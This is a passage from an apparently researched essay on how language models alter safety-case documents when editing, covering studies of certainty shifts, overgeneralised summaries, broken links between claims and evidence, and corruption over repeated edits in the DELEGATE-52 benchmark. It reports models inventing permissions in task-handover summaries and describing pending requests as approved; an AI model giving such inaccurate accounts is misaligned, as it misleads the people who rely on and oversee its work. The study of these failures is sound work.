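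### Changes in certainty

Of the properties that edits can change, researchers have measured certainty most directly. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to reword 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version in each pair expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. To check its ratings, the researchers had 129 people assess a sample of 240 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated better with the group's average than a typical person's did (0.47 against 0.34).

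A radiologist named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space on a chest X-ray. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence so that it gave the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on that version might start treatment too soon.

Five fairly small or older models changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific findings when they paraphrased them, and of 24–38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Belem and colleagues then compared small and large models from three developers on two of their tasks, which were rewriting a scientific finding as news and paraphrasing a radiology sentence:

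| Model | News: certainty changed | News: certainty raised | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

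The larger models mostly did better, but the problem remained. GPT-5.4 behaved differently from the others on news. It lowered the certainty of 31% of the findings and raised it for about half as many.

These rates probably overstate the danger of a light edit. They include slight changes, and the human judges often disagreed about which text was more certain. The models also had to reword every sentence, which a grammar correction doesn't require.

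The radiology results are probably the better guide to safety arguments. A radiology sentence describes one patient, just as TR-14 describes one pump, so a model can't substitute a familiar version of the claim from its training data. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the lower rates. When models reworked the complete findings section of a report, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of the sentences, although the researchers validated their method less thoroughly for longer texts. If the same rate applied to a safety case with 1,000 claims, models would change the certainty of 20 to 50 of them.

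Telling the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. When the researchers added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the level of certainty unchanged, the share of paraphrased scientific findings with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, so the average alone would show almost no bias even though the certainty of 40% of the findings had changed.

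### Overgeneralisation in summaries

"Shorten this chapter" is a request to summarise, and summaries often leave out the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantity or the particular group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. "The detector stops the pump" broadens the pump's test result in the first two ways.

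The changes can look trivial. One abstract reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe" and that surgeons could perform it successfully in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for these patients. The summary turned the results of one trial into a general statement about the treatment and replaced "successfully performed" with a stronger word, "effective".

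Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The summaries contained many more, especially when the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, with a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
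| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude was the exception, and its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts overall. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

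People overgeneralise too, so the researchers also compared models with the experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. But these experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more often than they did.

The models in this study are old now, and a broader statement isn't always false. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text contained the broader conclusions, not whether the evidence justified them. That standard is strict for a newspaper article but reasonable for a safety argument, where the author should decide how far a result extends.

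The two studies had conflicting results on a popular remedy, lowering the model's "temperature" so that it picks the most probable token more often. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token made changes of certainty more common. The studies used different models and tasks, so each result could be right for its own setting, and engineers have no good reason to rely on temperature.

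### Changes in obligations and permissions

There is little evidence on how models edit "shall" and "should". *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation in text by people and by a range of models. Models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but they matched or exceeded people on "must", "need to" and "cannot" in several kinds of writing. If this pattern carried over to editing, models might turn recommendations into requirements more readily than the reverse. But the study is not yet peer-reviewed, it covers text that models generated from scratch, and its word list leaves out "shall".

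The evidence on permissions is slightly better. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that AI agents write to hand over a task. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, added an unsupported restriction to 2.4% of its summaries and an unsupported permission to 1.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%. These are probably underestimates, because readers checked only the summaries that a simple automatic filter had flagged. In an earlier batch, most of the invented permissions either treated approval to delete one record as approval to delete others or described a pending request as approved.

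Many approvals in safety cases have similar limits. If a hospital's safety board approved the pump for a trial on one ward, calling the pump just "approved" in a summary would be the same error.

### Why training might favour these changes

Nobody has established why models change claims in these ways. A common suggestion is that the cause is training on people's ratings. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters' preference for confident answers, which may already lead models to guess at missing facts, also leads them to make broad statements. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this training rewards text that most people find convincing, but does not reward preserving what a particular author meant.

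Earlier research on question answering, cited by Belem and colleagues, offers some indirect support. It found that models began to prefer words that strengthen certainty only after they were trained on human feedback, and that people gave lower ratings to text that expressed uncertainty. But answering a question is a different task from rewriting somebody's sentence, and Belem and colleagues don't treat this as proof. Peters and Chin-Yee add that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence.

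A simple preference for confidence can't explain all the results, either. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it when writing news, GPT-5 mini softened the student's conclusion about self-driving cars, and the heavy users in the writing experiment produced more neutral essays. Perhaps raters like confidence about scientific results and balance on controversial questions, which would fit these cases but is also a guess.

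Models might instead be copying the habits of each genre. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt, which would match the difference Belem and colleagues found. If this is right, a model's performance on a safety case could depend on how many good ones were in its training data, and there may be few because many safety cases are confidential.

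It is also possible that models don't treat broad claims as a problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including broad unquantified ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did. The paper suggests that this could explain the broad claims in models' summaries, though a high rating doesn't show how a model will edit.

Belem and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the changes in certainty. Differences in sentence length did not fully account for the changes, although shorter sentences have less room for hedges. The researchers also asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and the changes in certainty. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the claims a model strengthens are the ones most likely to be true.

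## How edits weaken the link between claims and evidence

An edit can make an argument fail while leaving every sentence in it true, by breaking the link between a claim and its evidence. A reviewer who checks the sentences one at a time may miss the error.

### Sound sentences, unsound argument

Suppose several engineers wrote the pump's safety case, and their manager asks a model to make the terms consistent. One chapter refers to the "air-in-line detector" and another to the "air protection system", which consists of the detector, an alarm and the line filter. The model uses the second term throughout, so the document now claims that the air protection system limits air infusion, and cites TR-14. That may well be true, but TR-14 records only whether the detector stopped the pump. The citation wrongly suggests that someone has also shown that the alarm works.

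Deleting a sentence can do similar damage. Suppose the original passage ended with "All trials used saline, and the detector's response to fat emulsions is unknown." An engineer added this because a colleague had asked about milky fluids, so it records a defeater that nobody has answered. A model asked to cut the chapter by a third could easily drop this sentence, because the passage reads smoothly without it. The remaining sentences are unchanged, but readers will now assume that the claim covers any fluid.

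An edit can also make the text disagree with the GSN diagram. If engineers keep the diagram in a separate tool and a model edits only the prose, the diagram still shows the old claims. A reviewer could confirm that every claim in the diagram has evidence beneath it without noticing that the prose now makes a different claim. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, which draws on work with John Rushby, Bloomfield (2025) notes a similar risk when software translates claims into formal logic and the narrative stays in English.

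Finally, a model can replace reasoning about a specific pump with prose that would fit any pump, such as "The detector has undergone rigorous testing in line with industry best practice." That sentence doesn't identify the test, the version or the result, so a reviewer can't trace the claim to evidence and would find it hard to show that it's false.

### The wrong firmware version

Suppose the manufacturer updates the pump, and the title page of the safety case now reads "Infusion pump, firmware 2.4". An engineer asks a model to make the document consistent, and it changes the version number in the test passage to match:

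> In bench tests of firmware 2.4, the air-in-line detector stopped the pump in 1,196 of 1,200 trials (report TR-14). This supports the claim that the detector limits air infusion in adult use, provided the line filter is fitted.

Only one character is different, but nobody has tested firmware 2.4. Before the edit, a reviewer could see from the mismatched versions that the tests were older than the product, and could ask whether anyone had repeated them. The edit hides the mismatch, so reviewers no longer have a reason to ask. Even a reviewer who opens TR-14 to check the numbers will find 1,196 of 1,200 and miss the problem unless they also check the version.

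How much this matters depends on what the update changed. Suppose the engineers wanted fewer false alarms. The detector takes two readings as each bubble passes. Firmware 2.3 stops the pump if either reading shows air, but 2.4 stops it only if both do.

With firmware 2.3, the detector missed 4 bubbles in 1,200 trials, so both readings failed in about 1 in 300 trials. If the readings fail independently, each one fails with probability √(1/300), or about 5.8%. Firmware 2.4 misses a bubble if either reading fails, so its probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − 0.058)², or about 11%. That would be about 135 misses in 1,200 trials, rather than the four still listed in the edited safety case.

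The engineers could fix the mismatch properly by repeating the tests. If the update didn't affect air detection, they could instead add that as a claim, supported by a record of what changed. Or they could leave "2.3" in place and mark the claim about 2.4 as unsupported. All of these require someone to find out something about the pump.

The model did what the engineer asked, and a human copy editor might have done the same. But an engineer updating the passage by hand might have remembered that the tests came before the new firmware.

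### What NASA's reviewers concluded

Graydon and Lehman noticed growing interest in using AI to produce certification documents and wanted to know whether any science supported it. Their review, published in March 2025, found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. In twelve of these, the researchers hoped that models would do the job better, and in six they hoped to save money.

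Graydon and Lehman sorted the eight studies of models' performance into three designs, and some works used more than one.

Four works used a knowledge check, in which researchers quiz a model about the notation. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), for example, asked GPT-4 about the rules of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and had it generate sample elements. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, so a model could have learned them without being able to build an argument about a real system. For example, a model that knows GSN puts evidence in a circle may still be unable to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

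Six works ran replication checks, in which researchers ask a model to produce something people have already written, such as an argument or a list of defeaters. But the human versions came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have been repeating what it had already seen. These versions were also small academic examples, which leave out much of what standards such as those in aviation require. Matching such an example doesn't show that a model could write a full safety argument, or that the example itself was good.

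Comparative studies test which model or prompt works best, usually by measuring how closely each output matches a human-written version. They have the same weaknesses as replication checks, and the best of several models may still not be good enough.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had demonstrated that these tools are effective, and that the tools remain "experimental". They also doubt that the tools save much work, because they think the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, which cannot be automated. In their view, a model mostly saves typing, and they worry that it could make the thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to skip.

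This criticism of the evidence doesn't prove that models write bad arguments. The studies also used models that are now old. The objection about thinking applies less directly to editing, because an editor starts with an argument someone has already thought through. A model that only corrects spelling doesn't need to understand why TR-14 is sufficient. But in the firmware example, choosing the right version number was part of the thinking, even though it looked like a matter of consistency.

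### Filling in templates

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on completing assurance case patterns, which is easier than writing an argument from scratch. These patterns are templates with blanks, such as "{System} is acceptably safe". The researchers took patterns from published papers and compared the models' completed versions with the cases that people had made from the same patterns. They did this for four systems, including an infusion pump, and used a fifth as a worked example in some prompts.

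Without a pattern or other help, the models' output barely resembled the human versions. The table shows how GPT-4o performed with the pattern and a worked example. A similarity of 1 means that the texts used matching language. Two of the researchers also rated the cases from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), and the last column shows their average rating for the version with system information.

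| System | Similarity, with information about the system | Similarity, without it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.92 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.92 | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.73 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2.7 |

The drone's impressive score is poor evidence that GPT-4o can connect claims to evidence, because removing the information about the drone made almost no difference. The template may already have contained most of the wording, or GPT-4o may have seen the published case in training. The pump's pattern had the most blanks, and its cases received the worst rating.

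Most of the errors were structural. Where a pattern allowed any number of branches, the models had to determine how many the system needed. The human-written case for the underwater vehicle had 24 elements, but GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18. The models sometimes repeated a goal under the same identifier or left the template's marks for unfinished elements in place.

One more worrying reason for GPT-4o's 42 elements is that the model filled in two branches the human authors had left undeveloped, which in GSN means that the support is still missing. If an editing model did that to a working safety case, reviewers would no longer see that those branches needed work.

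Like embedding distance, these scores can miss a small but serious change. The study's "exact match" score measures how many characters two texts share, so it would stay above 0.99 if a model changed "2.3" to "2.4" in the pump passage.

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, used the same method on a driverless-car system. They first wrote a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. The safety case had 38 elements, including 15 goals and five pieces of evidence. Then they asked GPT-4o to recreate it from templates. They concluded, probably fairly, that combining human expertise with a model was promising.

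The study was also meant to test whether a model could outperform human experts, but its design can't show this. The design treats the human version as the correct answer, so a model that improved on that version would lose marks for being different.

### A nuclear safety chapter

Idaho National Laboratory's case study is closer to real safety work. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, generated one chapter of a safety analysis for a facility that will test small reactors, assuming it would host a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Their main tool, a pre-release Microsoft product, searched a library of engineering documents and gave the relevant extracts to GPT-4o.

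For one section, they gave the same prompt to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored all three outputs from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Quality | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. GPT-4o wrote 10,500, a figure that was not in any of the source documents. A building that leaked 8,000 would exceed the design limit but meet the one in the draft.

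Both newer models gave the correct limit, but accurate answers weren't always traceable to their sources. ChatGPT scored 5 for facts but only 2 for citation because it listed its sources at the end without linking individual statements to them. Claude cited a document and section for each technical detail.

The scores cover a single section, so they can't establish how reliable any of these models is. Claude scored highest, but its description of the reactor's shutdown system mentions two-out-of-four voting, in which the reactor shuts down if two of four channels detect a problem, and lists only three channels. The source documents may contain the same discrepancy, or there may be a fourth channel elsewhere. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote this passage as an example of good technical detail and don't comment on the numbers. A reviewer of a real safety case would need to know how many channels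 there are.

Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the full chapter that GPT-4o had written. It described emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It also gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. One analyst suspected that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. Some sections described what they should contain instead of supplying it, and others included leftover messages between the tool's AI agents.

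GPT-4o did not cause all of these problems. The reactor was hypothetical, so several values the analysts wanted didn't exist. The search software couldn't read tables or images, and the analysts didn't help write the prompts.

The researchers also varied how closely an extract had to match the prompt for the tool to use it. At a 20% threshold, the text included plausible features of nuclear plants in general, such as decontamination facilities, without a clear basis in the documents. At 100%, the text stayed close to the sources but omitted details such as the wind and snow loads. This was an informal test on one section, but it suggests that generic prose depends partly on which evidence the model receives. An engineer who pastes in a chapter without its test reports may get similarly generic text.

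The analysts estimated that the draft would save about half the time needed to write the chapter by hand, but nobody timed the work, and the researchers had no finished chapter in the same format to compare the draft with. The estimate could still be right, since an incomplete draft can be a useful start. In the study's abstract, the tool "is expected to" save this effort, but a later chapter describes the saving as "demonstrated".

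The study also contains a minor example of the firmware problem. It names Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its method and Sonnet 4.5 in its discussion of the results. An editor who made the version numbers match without asking the researchers might record the wrong model.

### The nearest thing to a measured edit

None of these studies gave a model an existing safety case to edit and then checked whether the evidence still supported each claim. Bloomfield reports the closest experiment, which used 285 claims from real, anonymised safety cases.

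The aim was to translate the claims into logic so that software could reason about them. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into English. The researchers compared the new sentence with the original:

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

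The model often dropped qualifiers. It changed "Internal and external non-nominal conditions" to "postulated non-nominal conditions", which removes two words that set the scope and adds "postulated". It also cut "necessary to support safe operations" from another claim. Where a claim was only a title, such as "Periodic review", the model had to add a verb, and so had to infer what the author was claiming.

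The 13% isn't an error rate for editing, because it comes from translating text into a subject, a verb and an object. That format has little room for conditions, so any translator would have lost some of them. Ordinary edits don't require such a restrictive format. Some of the losses were also harmless, such as the replacement of "as low as reasonably practicable" with ALARP, an abbreviation that safety engineers know well.

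The method could also miss errors. Bloomfield gives the example of a model that wrongly records in logic that a threat assessment "is adequate" instead of "is performed". The translation back into English would repeat "adequate", so a reviewer who checked the English against the logic would find that they agreed. The experiment also examined claims in isolation, so it can't show how many of them lost their evidence.

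### Would people do better?

People also write poor safety cases. Odu and colleagues judged GPT-4o against a hand-written case for Baidu Apollo that requires the system to predict an obstacle's position to within an average of one millimetre, which seems absurdly strict for a pedestrian who might change direction. The case also assumes that nobody has detected faulty behaviour in the component, so it leaves out the error log. The two co-authors who reviewed the first draft gave it nearly the highest possible marks. The case was a research exercise, and the team had no access to the driving data needed for a fuller analysis.

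People also duplicate identifiers, as the models did in the template study. Odu and colleagues found this fault in two of the published human-written cases, including the one for the infusion pump, and had to correct it before they could use those cases as benchmarks.

Bloomfield describes three outcomes when people struggle to write a safety case. Some write a good case because the struggle made them understand the system. Others write a good case despite the struggle, most of which went into managing a huge document. Others struggle and still write a bad case. He points out that UK nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way to show understanding. On this view, a tool that removes the clerical effort would be welcome, but one that removes the effort of understanding could leave a company with a well-written case for a system that nobody there understands.

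Bloomfield and Rushby see uses for automation. Their research tool builds the structure of a case from a top-level claim, the available evidence and a set of "theories", reusable rules for dividing one kind of claim into smaller ones. It can also flag evidence that no claim uses. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. Bloomfield calls the rest of the work "knitting". The tool relies on logical reasoning as well as language models, so it can enforce links that a model rewriting prose might break. But he warns that people may find the theories hard to understand.

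Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared models with experienced engineers on the documents that come before a safety case, including hazard analyses and safety requirements. She judged them on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles, and concluded that models are more promising as aids than as replacements. *Culture Clashes* (2026) examines uses of models throughout safety engineering and warns that their output may not meet the standard that safety-critical systems require.

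Graydon and Lehman accept that people make mistakes but deny that this alone justifies automation. A company could instead give its engineers a set of good argument patterns and a checklist of common defeaters. If the model's advantage comes from having learned such patterns, the engineers might get much of the same benefit without the risk of invented evidence. This alternative seems worth testing, but none of these studies tested it.

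### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of editing would start with complete safety cases that the models had never seen, along with the evidence those cases cite. Independent engineers would first record which claims the evidence supported. Engineers working alone, engineers with patterns and checklists, and engineers using a model would then make the same edits, such as shortening a chapter or updating it for a new version of the product. Comparing the last group's edits with those of a model working alone would show how much the engineers had contributed.

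Assessors who didn't know who had made each edit would trace every claim back to its evidence and count the broken links. They would also count the links that an edit had repaired, since a good editor might notice a mismatch that the authors had missed. Some of the documents should contain traps like the firmware mismatch, where the right response is to ask a question. The researchers would have to include the time spent checking each edit, or a quick edit that needed a day of review would appear to save time. Bloomfield adds that a study should examine effects on each role separately, because a tool that helps the author might make the regulator's job harder.

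The study would also have to be large. Suppose people break 1% of links when they edit and models break 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 2,300 links, and more if errors clustered in the same documents. The human-written cases in the template study had between 21 and 26 links each, so each group would need about 100 cases of that size.

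Researchers can't easily get that many, because companies keep their safety cases confidential. Odu and colleagues asked some developers for complete ones, mostly without success. Bloomfield suggests adding cases written by AI, but these might contain mainly the kinds of argument that models already handle well. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by running the comparison on its own safety cases and publishing only the number of links each group broke.

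## How errors build up over repeated edits

A safety case goes through many edits over its life. A model asked to revise one usually sees only the current version, so any change that an earlier edit made to a claim becomes the starting point for the next edit. Here is how a sentence from the pump passage could change over four invented edits:

| Edit | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | "This supports the claim that the detector limits air infusion in adult use, provided the line filter is fitted." | |
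| 1 | "This shows that the detector limits air infusion in adult use when the line filter is fitted." | Stronger support |
| 2 | "The detector limits air infusion in adults when the line filter is fitted." | No link to the tests |
| 3 | "The detector and line filter protect adults from air infusion." | Stronger claim, and the condition is gone |
| 4 | "The pump protects patients from air infusion." | Wider scope |

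A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before might accept all four edits, but I hope nobody would accept the full change from the first version to the last.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of repeated processing, in which each new version depends only on the one before it (the meaning of "Markovian"). The paper cites earlier research in which repeated processing distorted information even when the prompts asked models to preserve the meaning. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite texts five times, each time starting from their previous output, and found that the changes in certainty accumulated.

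### Ten round trips

Measuring damage over many edits is hard because somebody has to know what the correct document would look like after each one. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research avoid the problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, they asked a model to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then asked it to merge the files back into one list in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original, so the researchers could score the result without writing out any correct answers.

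The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, computer code and crystallography files. It contains 310 sets of real documents and 2,125 reversible tasks. The document the model edits is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or a few pages, and comes with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model can't look back at the original.

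The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each kind of document, because general-purpose measures tracked errors in meaning poorly. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. A change from 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg doesn't.

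A model could cheat by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers used GPT 5.4 to classify 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% of them as attempts at all or part of the task, and about one edit in six as only partial. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models performed.

### What the 19 models kept

The table shows average scores for seven of the models, as percentages.

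| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

After 20 interactions, the three best models had lost about 25% of their score on average, and all 19 together had lost about half. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* (2026) incorrectly reports that the best models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time". The 25% figure does not directly measure how often a model makes an error.

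A short trial can mislead. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead.

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a kind of document if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. By that standard, 17 of the 19 models were ready to edit Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Even 98% would be a poor result for a safety case. If 2% of 1,000 claims were false or altered after editing, the engineers would have to find those 20 claims.

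Models are improving quickly at this, as the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart. Models released since then seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores, and they may well do better. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark for AI agents that edit documents in their native file formats, found that performance fell substantially when tasks required agents to track more steps or preserve more of a document's structure. But it is a different test, so its results don't show how newer models would score on DELEGATE-52.

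### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. If it had lost the same proportion every time, it would have kept only 55.6% (0.943¹⁰), but the loss per round trip fell from 5.7% in the first to 0.8% in the tenth.

Part of the reason is that most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so the researchers repeated them. In a separate experiment on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% when it did one task and its inverse ten times, but only 66.9% when the tasks varied. This makes sense, because if converting the accounts to another format loses the notes, a second conversion can't lose them again.

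(Those two figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 88.5% instead of 87.1%, which is the table's value two round trips earlier. The researchers disclose that AI helped them write the appendix where this appears, but people also forget to update a sentence when a table changes.)

Repeated tasks can't fully explain the falling loss, since GPT 5.4's loss had already dropped to 4.0% by the fourth round trip, before any task was repeated. Some documents are probably harder than others. Suppose half the documents lose 11.4% in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. The average after one round trip would still be 94.3%, but after ten it would be 64.9% instead of 55.6%, because the easy documents would stay intact.

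So the slowdown doesn't show that a model becomes more careful as a document gets older. A safety case that needs a new kind of edit every year might resemble the early round trips more than the later ones. The loss also continued when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%, with no sign of levelling off.

### Rare, large failures

Laban and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a few disastrous round trips, although the averages look like a gradual decline. Critical failures, which they defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, caused 81% of the total loss for GPT 5.4 and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus.

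Only 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure at all. These failures cost 26.4 points per run on average, so the runs that had any must have lost about 26.4 / 0.552 = 48 points to them. Everything else cost only 6.3 points per run. Probably few documents ended up near the 71.5% average, with many almost intact and others roughly half ruined. (Scores sometimes recover after a drop, so this is approximate.)

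The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 19.2 / 0.381 = 50 points. Its bad runs were therefore just as bad as GPT 5.4's, and it scored higher because it had fewer of them.

This makes it hard for a company to learn from its own experience. 57.5% of GPT 5.4's runs had no critical failure in the first five round trips, but 22% of those runs had one in the next five. A team that had seen no critical failure after five round trips might reasonably have stopped checking closely by then.

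I think this result is easy to misapply to safety cases, though, because the critical failures that cause most of the loss in points may not cause most of the danger. A one-digit error, such as a wrong firmware version, might barely affect the score, but reviewers are less likely to notice it than a ruined chapter.

### Deleted content and corrupted content

As described earlier, deletion accounts for most of the damage by the weakest models, while the strongest mostly distort or invent content. GPT 4o lost 85 points and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 27. If the reported shares apply to these totals, GPT 4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 24 to corruption, while Opus lost only six or seven to deletion and about 20 to corruption. So Opus deletes far less than GPT 4o but corrupts almost as much. This comparison slightly understates Opus's improvement, because Opus had far more text left to corrupt,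 and the shares come from only 38 of the 52 kinds of document.

The experiment didn't test why models differ in this way. A plausible reason is that weaker models end long outputs too early or lose track of entries, while stronger models reliably produce a document of the right length, so most of their remaining errors are in its content.

The measured split between deletion and corruption also depends on the counting method. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, and treated any shortfall as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption. If a model drops one hazard from a list of 40 and invents another, the count is still 40, so this method would record only corruption. This might partly explain why their other method, which labels individual failures, found a smaller difference between models.

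Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because the document still looks complete. A deleted section leaves a gap in the numbering or a broken cross-reference. It also makes the file shorter, so one data scientist interviewed by IT Brew recommends checking the word count of documents that aren't supposed to change, though this can't detect a changed number.

Later edits can also make a corrupted number look more credible. Suppose an edit changes "1,196 of 1,200 trials" to "1,199 of 1,200", and an engineer later asks a model to add the failure rate. The model correctly calculates 0.08% from the altered count, but the true rate is 0.33%. The two numbers in the safety case are now consistent, and only someone who opens TR-14 will find out that both are wrong.

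Deletions can also prevent later edits. In some of the worst DELEGATE-52 runs, the model could not carry out the next instruction because earlier errors had removed the content it referred to.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

The researchers tested the effect of length by making versions of five documents in six sizes. These are GPT 5.4's scores for three of the sizes:

| Length | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
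|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The largest version is as long as about 15 pages of ordinary prose, and a 500-page safety case would be more than 30 times as long. We can't extrapolate that far from five documents, all of them lists of entries such as calendars and playlists. An engineer would probably have the model edit a safety case that long one chapter at a time anyway.

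Irrelevant files also did more harm as the edits went on. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after one round trip and 6.3 points higher after ten. But leaving out files can also cause errors in a safety case, because a model that doesn't receive the evidence may fill the text with generic statements, as GPT-4o did in the nuclear study. An engineer should presumably supply only the reports that the passage cites.

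Single round trips with GPT 5.2 give some idea of which documents and tasks are hardest, though all of the effects were small. Scores were lower for natural prose than for structured data, which is a concern for safety cases. They were higher for repetitive documents, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that repetition makes copying harder. Both could be true if a regular format helps a model keep a table in order but the model still mixes up very similar passages. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, were harder than local ones.

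Errors may also build up when image models repeatedly edit GSN diagrams stored as pictures. In a small test with six photographs, the best image model scored only 30% after 20 interactions. The edits included changing the season and repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, so the result may not apply to diagrams made of boxes and arrows.

### What the test leaves out

DELEGATE-52 requires every task to be reversible, which excludes many common editing jobs. It can't test "shorten this chapter", because nobody can recover a full chapter from its summary, or "improve the style", because that request has many acceptable answers. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the changes in certainty and scope that such requests tend to cause.

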